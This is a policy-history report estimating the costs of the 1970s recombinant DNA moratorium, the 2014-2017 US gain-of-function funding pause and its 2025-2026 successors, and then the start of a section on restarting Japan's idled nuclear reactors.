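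Recombinant DNA experiments usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, but postponed that part of the work after the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Two years later, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed how easily bacteria could take up and copy recombined plasmids. Scientists who heard Boyer describe the method at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

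### From the moratorium to relaxed rules

The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its recommendations in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It asked them only to weigh carefully any plan to insert animal DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), the fuller account, shows that the moratorium was partial, although the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as covering recombinant DNA research in general. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in July 1975 and administered the rules for six years.

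About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed that work should resume with safeguards, but that some experiments should still not go ahead. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Cohen and the geneticists James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

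NIH released its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Fredrickson did not wait for the environmental impact statement that the campaign group Friends of the Earth demanded in court. According to the library's other history, *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the final statement came out in October 1977, so waiting for it would have delayed the guidelines by sixteen months.

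The guidelines combined physical containment, which kept microbes inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which meant using microbes that were unlikely to survive if they got out.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
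| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

If someone spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten would be expected to survive. This protection let researchers do some work in simpler buildings than it would otherwise have required.

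Each type of experiment required a level of both kinds of containment, depending on where the DNA came from and how much the researcher knew about it. In a "shotgun" experiment, a scientist cuts up all of an animal's DNA and inserts the pieces into bacteria at random, so nobody knows in advance what a given bacterium will carry. The working group on animal DNA at Asilomar put these experiments in its highest hazard class. It worried most about DNA from mammals, which seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. These were guesses, and Fredrickson writes that the group applied its containment levels "arbitrarily".

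NIH did not relax the rules substantially until revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. The revisions eased the requirements for work with *E. coli* and made researchers' own institutions responsible for enforcement. NIH quickly relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

### How long was the delay?

The estimate of two or three years comes from LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University who served three terms on the RAC. He gives it in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001) but shows no calculation. He admires the committee's work, so he may have leaned towards a low figure.

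A better estimate is difficult because no major scientific country lacked rules and could serve as a comparison. Canada and several western European governments agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) as a key actor in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Walters adds that industrial countries seem to have relaxed their rules at roughly the same time.

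Walters's figure of two or three years is best read as an upper limit on the average delay across the field. Four and a half years passed between the call for a moratorium and the revised guidelines, so an average loss of two or three years would mean that about half of the field's work stopped for the whole period. That seems too much for a field that cloned a rat insulin gene in 1977 and produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Some lines of research did lose more, however. Anyone who wanted to put tumour virus genes into bacteria had to wait for years, while someone moving harmless genes between related bacteria hardly had to wait at all.

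Scientists also followed the rules less strictly than the text required. Kevin Struhl, who was doing such experiments at the time, recalls that laboratories complied "grudgingly". In his review of Fredrickson's memoir (Struhl 2001), he writes that the guidelines did not make clear whether they covered the recombinant DNA itself. In practice, researchers treated the DNA as exempt, because otherwise they would have had to disinfect electron microscopes and centrifuges after every use.

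Some of the work moved to other materials and other people. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, follows two of Berg's graduate students in the years before the moratorium. In 1972 Janet Mertz joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid by a new and much simpler method, but she destroyed the product instead of putting it into *E. coli*. The other student, John Morrow, chose frog DNA, which worried people less, and by October 1973 he had cloned it in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer. The field therefore had its first cloned animal gene within about a year and a half of Mertz's experiment. Mertz herself lost more than the field did, since she left recombinant DNA research and Cohen and Boyer got the patent on the technique.

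### The missing revision procedure

Walters thinks the lack of a clear process for revising the first guidelines did more damage than their strictness. The National Library of Medicine notes that the 1976 guidelines did include a provision for amendment, but Walters suggests that without a timetable or an agreed procedure, a proposal to relax the rules could look like an attempt to break them. NIH may have been slower still because Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary above it, took an active interest and members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulator.

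The order of events supports Walters. One of the main fears at Asilomar was that an experiment might turn K-12 into a dangerous gut germ. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that this was not a serious hazard. NIH did not ease the rules until January 1979, at least a year later. That wait was longer than the moratorium and affected more kinds of experiment. By then even Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, was complaining that the RAC had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Fredrickson had preferred guidelines to binding regulations partly because they would be easier to revise, yet the first major revision took two and a half years.

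The 1979 guidelines set out a procedure for further changes, and most of the restrictions were gone about three years later. The procedure wasn't the only reason, since there was also more evidence by then and less political pressure. Milder rules in 1976 would also have saved time, but NIH had little data to justify them, whereas it could have set a date for reviewing the rules without any data.

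Strict rules also delayed the evidence that could have justified relaxing them. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the Asilomar statement, later asked how anyone could find out the real danger without experiments that carried at least some risk. Fredrickson agrees that the Asilomar scheme "paradoxically hobbled" the measurement of risk.

The polyoma experiment shows how the restrictions made it harder to test the risks they were meant to address. Polyoma is a virus that causes tumours in mice. The plan was to put its DNA into *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice and see whether the mice became infected. The result would reveal a lot about whether cloned virus genes could escape and cause disease, but Berg's committee had asked scientists not to join animal virus DNA to bacterial DNA. In a recollection published by EMBO, a European scientist says that Ken Murray of Edinburgh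 had to do the work under high containment at Porton Down, a British germ warfare establishment. The European group came to regard NIH's approach as "just madness".

Kourilsky's argument is limited because some useful evidence did not require a risky experiment. The British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith presented results at Asilomar suggesting that ordinary K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to consider such evidence properly. Better use of existing data might also have saved time.

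### The race to make human insulin

After Asilomar, several groups competed to produce human insulin in bacteria. The containment rules affected each group differently, so comparing the groups is a useful way to test how much the rules slowed research.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 1976 to early 1977 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspends part of the research at its universities |
| January to March 1977 | A UCSF researcher clones the rat insulin gene with an uncertified plasmid |
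| February 1977 | Boyer, for the new company Genentech, arranges for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene |
| December 1977 | Genentech announces a smaller human hormone, somatostatin, made with an artificial gene |
| July 1978 | Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard makes rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin |
| September 1978 | Genentech announces human insulin |
| 31 October 1978 | Harvard's own P3 laboratory opens |
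| January 1979 | NIH's revised guidelines take effect |

Gilbert's group faced the most obstacles. Harvard is in Cambridge, where Mayor Alfred Vellucci convened the city council to try to stop the work. Time's *Doomsday*, a report from the period, describes this as a continuation of his long feud with the university. The resulting moratorium lasted about six months. The National Library of Medicine dates the council's hearings to the summer of 1977, but the moratorium had ended before then. It ended more than a year before Gilbert's success with rat proinsulin, so it can explain only part of his group's difficulties.

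The lack of suitable laboratories lasted longer. In *A Scientific Race*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper, Gil (1978) says that Gilbert had borrowed a P3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a year while Harvard finished its own. NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* two months after the Harvard laboratory opened, so some of the money spent on it may have paid for protection its users no longer needed.

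Working with the human gene required P4 containment. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, Gilbert recalls flying to England with students and "a laboratory in a kit". They worked at Porton Down for a month and failed. They had only one chance there, whereas at home they could have tried again the following week. The centre attributes the trip to a moratorium, but the national moratorium had ended in 1975, and the P4 requirement came from the guidelines. Yi writes that the group was limited to cloning rat genes in Britain, but Gil's report from the time places the rat work at MIT, and Gilbert says he went to England for human insulin.

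Genentech avoided P4 by using an artificial insulin gene instead of the natural one. Insulin consists of 51 amino acids in a known order, and three DNA letters encode each one, so chemists could work out a suitable sequence of about 150 letters and build it. NIH had written its strictest rules for fragments of natural DNA that might carry an unknown virus. An artificial gene contained only what the chemists put there. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and turned to Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

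Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have won. That is plausible, but the artificial gene also had a technical advantage, because the chemists did not have to find the natural one in human tissue. Yi dates Genentech's press conference to 6 September 1979, but Gil reported the announcement in November 1978, so the year must be 1978.

The rules delayed work at UCSF mainly because a researcher, Axel Ullrich, broke them by mistakenly using a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory eventually destroyed the clones, and the group published a version of the experiment with a certified plasmid. The group finished that version only three weeks after the certification, which raised suspicions about whether it had done the work as described. According to Gilbert, a rival, the group had the insulin gene in bacteria by late 1978 but could not get them to express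 it. If his account is reliable, a scientific problem was holding UCSF back by then.

The rules clearly affected who won the race and how. It is harder to show that they delayed human insulin, because Genentech quickly got around them by using an artificial gene. Even a delay of a year or two would have done limited harm, since diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle. But insulin was an easy case. Gilbert pointed out that an artificial gene was practical only for a small protein, so scientists who wanted to make larger human proteins could not avoid P4 this way.

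### What the rules cost and what they bought

No total exists for the money spent on containment. Universities across the country built P3 laboratories, and NIH converted abandoned germ warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland to an even higher standard. The rules also took up senior people's time. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half of his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. Berg told a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to an anniversary article in Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

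| Entry | Recombinant DNA, mainly in the United States |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Containment laboratories, weakened bacteria and administration; no total |
| Write-offs and compensation | A few destroyed clones, and laboratories built for rules that NIH soon relaxed; no compensation |
| Delay | Two or three years at most in Walters's estimate, and probably less on average |
| External harm | Later medicines and findings; not measured |
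| Harm avoided | Accidents, with a probability that now looks very low; some infections from better laboratory habits |
| Who pays | Taxpayers and universities; researchers who worked with virus or mammalian DNA; possibly patients |

The rules may have helped prevent a law that would have been harder to change. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, and none passed. Fredrickson feared that a statute would write the fears of the moment into law. NIH took two and a half years to revise its own guidelines, and Congress could easily have taken longer to amend a statute. But the guidelines were only part of the reason no bill passed, since Congress was also badly divided. The scientists' own warning had also helped create the demand for a law.

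The effect on public trust was also mixed. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits the scientists with unusual openness towards the press, the public and other disciplines. Walters thinks that raising the alarm before anyone was harmed made people more confident that scientists would be honest about later risks. In the short run, though, it made people less confident. Time reported that newspapers, which had paid little attention before Asilomar, responded with alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Trust recovered only after years of public meetings and published records, and after NIH added more people from outside science to the RAC in late 1978. By 1980 companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting their production plans to the committee. Fredrickson believed this had prevented delays in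 getting from the laboratory to the factory.

Safer laboratories are the most dependable benefit, because they were worth having no matter how risky recombinant DNA was. Biochemists were starting to work with viruses without training in microbiology, and some still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better physical precautions among the conference's most important results. Some of the improvement would have come anyway, since many virus laboratories had started to adopt safer practices before 1974.

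### Was the danger imaginary?

Watson signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, later calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Struhl says nearly everyone doing the experiments thought the hazards were negligible. They argued that a single gene in an unfamiliar bacterium was much safer than an intact tumour virus, which had evolved to infect animals. No recombinant organism from a laboratory has since caused an epidemic.

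That record shows the risk was low, but scientists in 1974 did not have it. They did know that germs could get into the people who handled them. Around the time of a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Berg had his staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to the virus, though none was reported ill. Scientists in 1975 also did not know that most genes of higher organisms contain introns, which are interruptions that bacteria cannot remove. The discovery of introns showed that a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to work in *E. coli* than had been thought, and it was one of NIH's reasons for relaxing the rules.

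A short pause for a few kinds of experiment was therefore reasonable given what people knew. The critics have a stronger case against the rules of 1977 and 1978, because containment for *E. coli* had still not changed after the Falmouth conference. Laboratories have had no epidemic under the relaxed rules, so we cannot conclude from the safety record since then that the stricter guidelines prevented an accident.

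### What the scientists left out

Other critics accept that there was a risk but object to who defined it. The biologist David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by setting aside human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not invite him. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

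The people who made the decisions had a lot to lose from strict rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists held more than $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA research. It also quoted Wallace Rowe, a member of NIH's advisory committee, on how young geneticists saw the work: "You're dead if you don't do it."

Yi shows that Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter calling for the moratorium. The university faced a filing deadline, and it promised NIH that it would administer the patent to prevent misuse. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Berg learned of the dispute shortly before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, so few of the scientists there knew about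 the patent.

Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, since Stanford could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of a licence. The idea had some merit, because NIH's main sanction was to withdraw research grants, and a private company might not have any. But Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled anyone's conduct in the race to produce insulin. The Stanford official who managed the patent had admitted in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' restraint.

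Asilomar's narrow agenda kept the moratorium short. Experts could reach a provisional answer about containment in four days, but not about eugenics or the ownership of genes, and a pause that depended on those questions might have lasted years. Biological weapons were also excluded, but they already had their own forum. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. Patents and company money had no such forum, and the organisers could have asked participants to declare their financial interests without prolonging the pause.

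## What did the 2014–2017 gain-of-function funding pause cost?

The US pause on gain-of-function funding affected at most 21 research projects, and the government let nearly half of them continue. The others waited more than three years, and several probably never resumed. By comparison, the recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months. Nobody seems to have estimated the full cost of the pause, though the financial cost was almost certainly small. Later rule changes have affected far more people. Research institutions prepared for a new policy due in May 2025, but the White House overrode it the day before it took effect, and the government issued a different one in July 2026.

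### What the pause covered

In biology, gain of function means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The policy debate is about the small part of gain-of-function research that might make a virus more harmful or easier to catch. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017), a digest of press reports, traces the debate to 2011, when scientists disclosed that they had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Biosecurity experts estimated that the strain could kill as many as 40 million people if it escaped. Researchers voluntarily halted this kind of work on bird flu in early 2012.

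The government announced a funding pause on 17 October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories that were unrelated to the H5N1 studies. Under the terms in NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), federal agencies would provide no new money for research that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route.

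Much related research could continue during the pause. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses and track influenza outbreaks (U.S. Government, 2014). They could also run computer models and study isolated genes, as long as they didn't produce infectious virus with the listed traits. The pause didn't apply to research funded by other governments or private sponsors. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that the private sector carries out a quarter of US research on human pathogens, although that figure covers far more than gain-of-function work.

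The effect on federally funded researchers depended on how the government paid them. Agencies stopped affected work done under contracts and asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily. But NIH also withheld continuation funding, so anyone who carried on could expect no more money for those experiments. NIH still accepted applications and did not score proposals lower for including paused work. The head of a funding agency could exempt research "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

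### Eighteen projects or twenty-one?

Published counts of the affected projects differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) gives 18 projects and contracts, 7 of which later received exemptions. But when the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins told the New York Times that it had affected 21 projects, 10 of which had received exceptions.

The lower figure comes from the beginning of the pause, when NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered and asked the scientists in charge to check. The U.S. Government said in November 2014 that the number might change as those discussions continued. Collins was speaking three years later, and according to Newser, agencies had granted the exceptions over several years.

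Both counts leave 11 projects without an exception, and those 11 matter most in assessing what the pause cost. The simplest explanation for the difference between the counts is that officials added three projects to the list and later exempted three more. The totals alone can't confirm this, because some projects may have left the list while others joined it.

Even those 11 projects did not necessarily lose their grants. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record of later reviews by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes two bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and received funding. When the pause began, the money for the affected experiments went to other research within the same awards. Their loss was therefore the difference between what the postponed experiments would have been worth and what the replacement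 research was worth.

The delay lasted longer than the pause. NIAID did not release money for the postponed work until 2019, after a further review, so the two projects waited more than four years. Support for one of them ended in August 2020, leaving at most 20 months for its postponed work.

Collins did not expect many of the other 11 projects to resume. He told Science that they were "probably obsolete" and that researchers who wanted to continue would probably have to apply again. How much was lost depends on why a study became obsolete. The loss was small if another laboratory had answered the same question by a safer method, but it was the whole value of the work if the question went unanswered until it no longer mattered.

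### A one-year review that took three

The government planned to write a permanent policy during the pause and expected this to take 12 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, would recommend the rules. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, would hold one symposium early in the process and another to discuss the board's draft.

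The advisory board published its final recommendations in May 2016, 19 months into the pause. The White House turned them into guidance for agencies in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own review framework on 19 December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, so half of its 38 months came after the board had finished. As with the recombinant DNA rules, officials had no deadline for finishing the new policy, and the pause was meant to last until it was ready.

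The new framework covered more kinds of pathogen than the pause but set a higher threshold for danger. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. A multidisciplinary panel had to review any proposal for an experiment that could be expected to produce such a pathogen by making a germ more transmissible or virulent before HHS funded it. Collins gave the hypothetical example of an airborne Ebola virus, which the pause would not have covered. But the pause had applied to experiments with any influenza virus, including mild strains, whereas the framework applied only if the result was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

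Applicants had to show that their laboratory was secure, that the results would be of practical use and that no safer method could produce them. By ASPR's count, only four projects ever reached the panel:

| Referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Approved with changes |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | Approved with changes |
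| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Funded without the high-risk part |
| 2024 | Not disclosed, because NIAID did not fund it | Rejected |

The first two were the projects left over from the pause, so in the seven years to the end of 2024 the panel received only two new ones. It refused the high-risk work in both, which suggests that it took its task seriously. It is less clear whether enough projects reached it. NIH's own programme officials decided which proposals to refer, and HHS was the only department to set up a review. HHS was also the only department to report funding such research, so the others may have had nothing to review. The number may also be low because scientists stopped proposing this kind of experiment.

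### How much was lost?

| Entry | Gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Staff time for the review and symposia, and other research in place of the paused work; no total |
| Write-offs and compensation | Unfinished experiments in up to 11 projects; not measured |
| Delay | 38 months for projects without an exception, and more than four years for at least two |
| External harm | Vaccines, treatments or warnings that came later or never; not measured |
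| Harm avoided | The risk of an accidental or deliberate release; not measured |
| Who pays | The researchers and their institutions; possibly the public, which also gains from any lower risk |

How much the delay mattered depends on how useful the research was, which scientists dispute. Supporters argue that viruses mutate constantly, so finding out which mutations are dangerous lets governments prepare vaccines before those mutations appear in nature. Some say they already use such findings to decide which influenza vaccines to stockpile. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long pressed for stricter rules, told STAT in 2017 that these experiments "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". If he is right, the public lost almost nothing from the pause.

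The exceptions are evidence that at least some of the work was valuable. To grant one, the head of an agency had to state in writing that the research was urgently necessary. By Collins's figures, 10 of the 21 projects received exceptions, so the government itself considered nearly half of the paused projects urgent. The exceptions limited the damage, though some of these projects must have lost time before receiving them.

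Nobody can say whether the pause was worth it, because its effects on the risk of an escape and on deaths in the next natural pandemic are far too small to measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pause cost $50 million in lost and delayed research and that each life is worth $5 million. It would then break even if it prevented ten expected deaths. If an escaped virus could kill 40 million people, lowering the chance of an escape by one in four million would be enough. But if the delayed research would have saved ten lives in the next natural pandemic, the cost of the pause would double. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents, and that some researchers doubt whether a risk-benefit assessment could ever settle the question. Others reply that people in many fields make such assessments with incomplete data.

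The pause cost little money and was fairly orderly, because it involved few projects and at least some kept their funding. For scientists who did not get an exception, it was a serious interruption that lasted three times as long as planned. Critics who say the rule was too narrow to change much are questioning its benefits. If most of the dangerous work continued with private or foreign money, or because officials decided that the pause did not apply, then the pause also prevented almost no harm.

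### The dispute over coronavirus research

The best-known argument about the scope of the pause concerns a bat coronavirus project that NIH began funding in 2014. The EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, held the grant, and its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did some of the work. In results published in 2016, the researchers reported that modified bat coronaviruses could infect human cells.

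Some critics say the pause should have stopped this work and that HHS should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Defenders reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that the project met the criteria of neither the pause nor the framework.

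The wording of the pause does not settle the dispute. The pause covered "SARS viruses". The U.S. Government specified in a footnote that influenza meant any influenza virus, but it added no such note for SARS, so it is unclear whether a related bat virus counts. The rule also depended on what someone could reasonably have expected before the experiment, so the results alone cannot show whether the pause applied. NIH's position is stronger on the effects in mammals, because the rule required greater harm or transmissibility in them, and infecting cells does not by itself demonstrate either.

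In unclear cases, the agency that funded the research decided whether the pause covered it. NIH was therefore interpreting the limits on its own grants, so critics found its conclusion hard to accept even where the text supported it. How officials classified this project doesn't show where COVID-19 came from. A House of Representatives subcommittee split on that question in December 2024. The majority considered a laboratory or research accident likely, while the minority found that a natural origin also remained plausible.

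### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It lowered the threshold for a pandemic pathogen from high virulence to "moderate to severe disease" and required institutions as well as funding agencies to review the research. It also tightened oversight of work on the germs and toxins the government already regulates as especially dangerous.

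That policy did not take effect on 6 May 2025 as planned. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Until then, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already drawn up plans and procedures for the 2024 rules. NIH withdrew its instructions for those rules two days after the order.

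The new suspension was much stricter than the 2014 pause. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, ruled out exceptions and gave every grant holder until 30 June to check all ongoing work.

| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| Test | Likely to increase harm or respiratory transmission in mammals | Seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, with possible significant consequences for society |
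| Existing work | Contracts stopped, grants paused voluntarily | Funding suspended, or ended for some foreign research |
| Exceptions | Yes, from the head of the agency | None |
| New applications | Accepted, but not funded for paused work | Not accepted |
| Projects | 18 or 21, less exceptions | 40 |
| Planned length | 12 months | 120 days, until a new policy |
| Actual length | 38 months | Still in force in November 2026 |

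The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more stable or more resistant to useful treatments, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Many ordinary experiments might have one of these outcomes to some degree. Whether the order covered an experiment therefore depended on whether the outcome "could result in significant societal consequences", and the order did not explain how to judge that.

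NIH staff disagreed about this almost at once. According to an NIH statement reposted by OncoDaily, NIAID employees listed the projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. A project could therefore lose its funding because it might meet the definition, before anyone had decided whether it did.

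*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report republished by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, says that 40 projects stopped and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research and one of the seven outcomes, which may be why so many of these projects were on the list. The suspension also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen. Neither kind of project is likely to start a pandemic, so delaying them is likely to do more harm to research, for each unit of risk avoided, than the narrower pause of 2014 did.

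### What replaced the suspended rules

The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. The order had allowed 120 days, but *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. NIH announced it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier rules, including the guidance behind the 2017 framework, and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition.

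The policy sorts experiments by how likely they are to produce one of the seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious:

- Where a researcher intends such an outcome, or there is a "substantial risk" of it, federal agencies may not pay for the work.
- Where experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", the work counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund it only after a single new review body for the whole government has examined it.
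- Where experts would consider it possible but highly unlikely, the work needs no special review.

None of these thresholds is numerical, so two careful committees could easily put the same experiment in different groups. The text is also inconsistent. It allows agencies to fund potentially dangerous research after review and requires a plan for reducing the risk, but defines that plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits of new medicines against the harm, but it is unclear how this fits with a complete ban.

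Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has warned that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead. That would address the risk of accidents, but not the risk that someone might deliberately misuse a published result.

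Some of the gaps from 2014 remain. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. The executive order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but the 2026 policy leaves that to a working group. It also states that a full ban would need new legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must now report such work even when someone else pays for it, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules.

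The suspension continued under the new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the new review body exists, which was due by 18 October, and NIH has published detailed requirements, which were due by 17 November. After that, projects that need a review could wait another 90 days or more for a recommendation. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the research as paused.

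### What the changes cost institutions

No one has totaled what universities have spent on these rules. Part of the spending went to preparing for the 2024 policy, and that preparation lost much of its value when the White House changed its policy. Some of the work may have been reusable, since the 2026 policy also requires institutions to review risky research.

Uncertainty about the rules could also take up a laboratory's time, even if none of its research was dangerous. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, which advised staff on the 2025 order, said there was no clear guidance on how scientists could show that their research fell outside the definition. It recommended contacting the funding agency and, if officials there wanted a formal answer, writing a justification for the university to check and submit.

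The 2026 policy makes this a permanent duty. Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, stresses that institutions must assess all their life sciences research, including work that nobody considers risky. Those with research that might qualify need a review committee of at least five experts and an official to certify applications, and staff need annual training. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties make it safest for a university to report or avoid borderline research, which gives some support to Gronvall's fear of a chilling effect.

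Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their committees and procedures. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, but another gives them 180. If an agency takes 180 days, its guidance could appear on the day institutions have to be ready. Institutions that start before the guidance appears may have to pay to redo the work, as they did after May 2025.

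The same universities face another change. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering every kind of biological hazard. NIH says the policy would remove red tape for low-risk research, so it could eventually save institutions money. But their safety committees would have to learn the new system while still working out what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

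## What does it cost to restart a technology after stopping it?

NIH lifted the gain-of-function pause with a single notice. A large nuclear reactor that has stood idle for years is much harder to restart, and most available figures for the cost fall between $1 billion and $4 billion. Japan has spent that much on reactors it never dismantled. Germany is dismantling its reactors, and published estimates for restarting them range from €320 million to €3 billion each.

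One decision can stop a technology, but restarting it requires working equipment, a licence to run it, trained operators, suppliers who still make the parts, and a government and neighbours willing to accept it. These disappear at different speeds. A licence can lapse on the day a law takes effect, and operators retire or find other jobs within a few years, but steel and concrete last for decades if maintained. The restart date depends on whichever takes longest to restore, so an owner can spend heavily on equipment and still have to wait for government approval.

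### What Japan paid while its reactors stood idle

Japan had 54 reactors before the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. All of them had stopped by May 2012. Two then ran for about a year, but the first restart under new safety rules came only in August 2015. Utilities brought old coal, gas and oil plants back into use, and fossil fuels' share of electricity rose from 62 to 88 per cent. Japan's economy ministry put the cost of replacing nuclear power at about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65 per cent of GDP.

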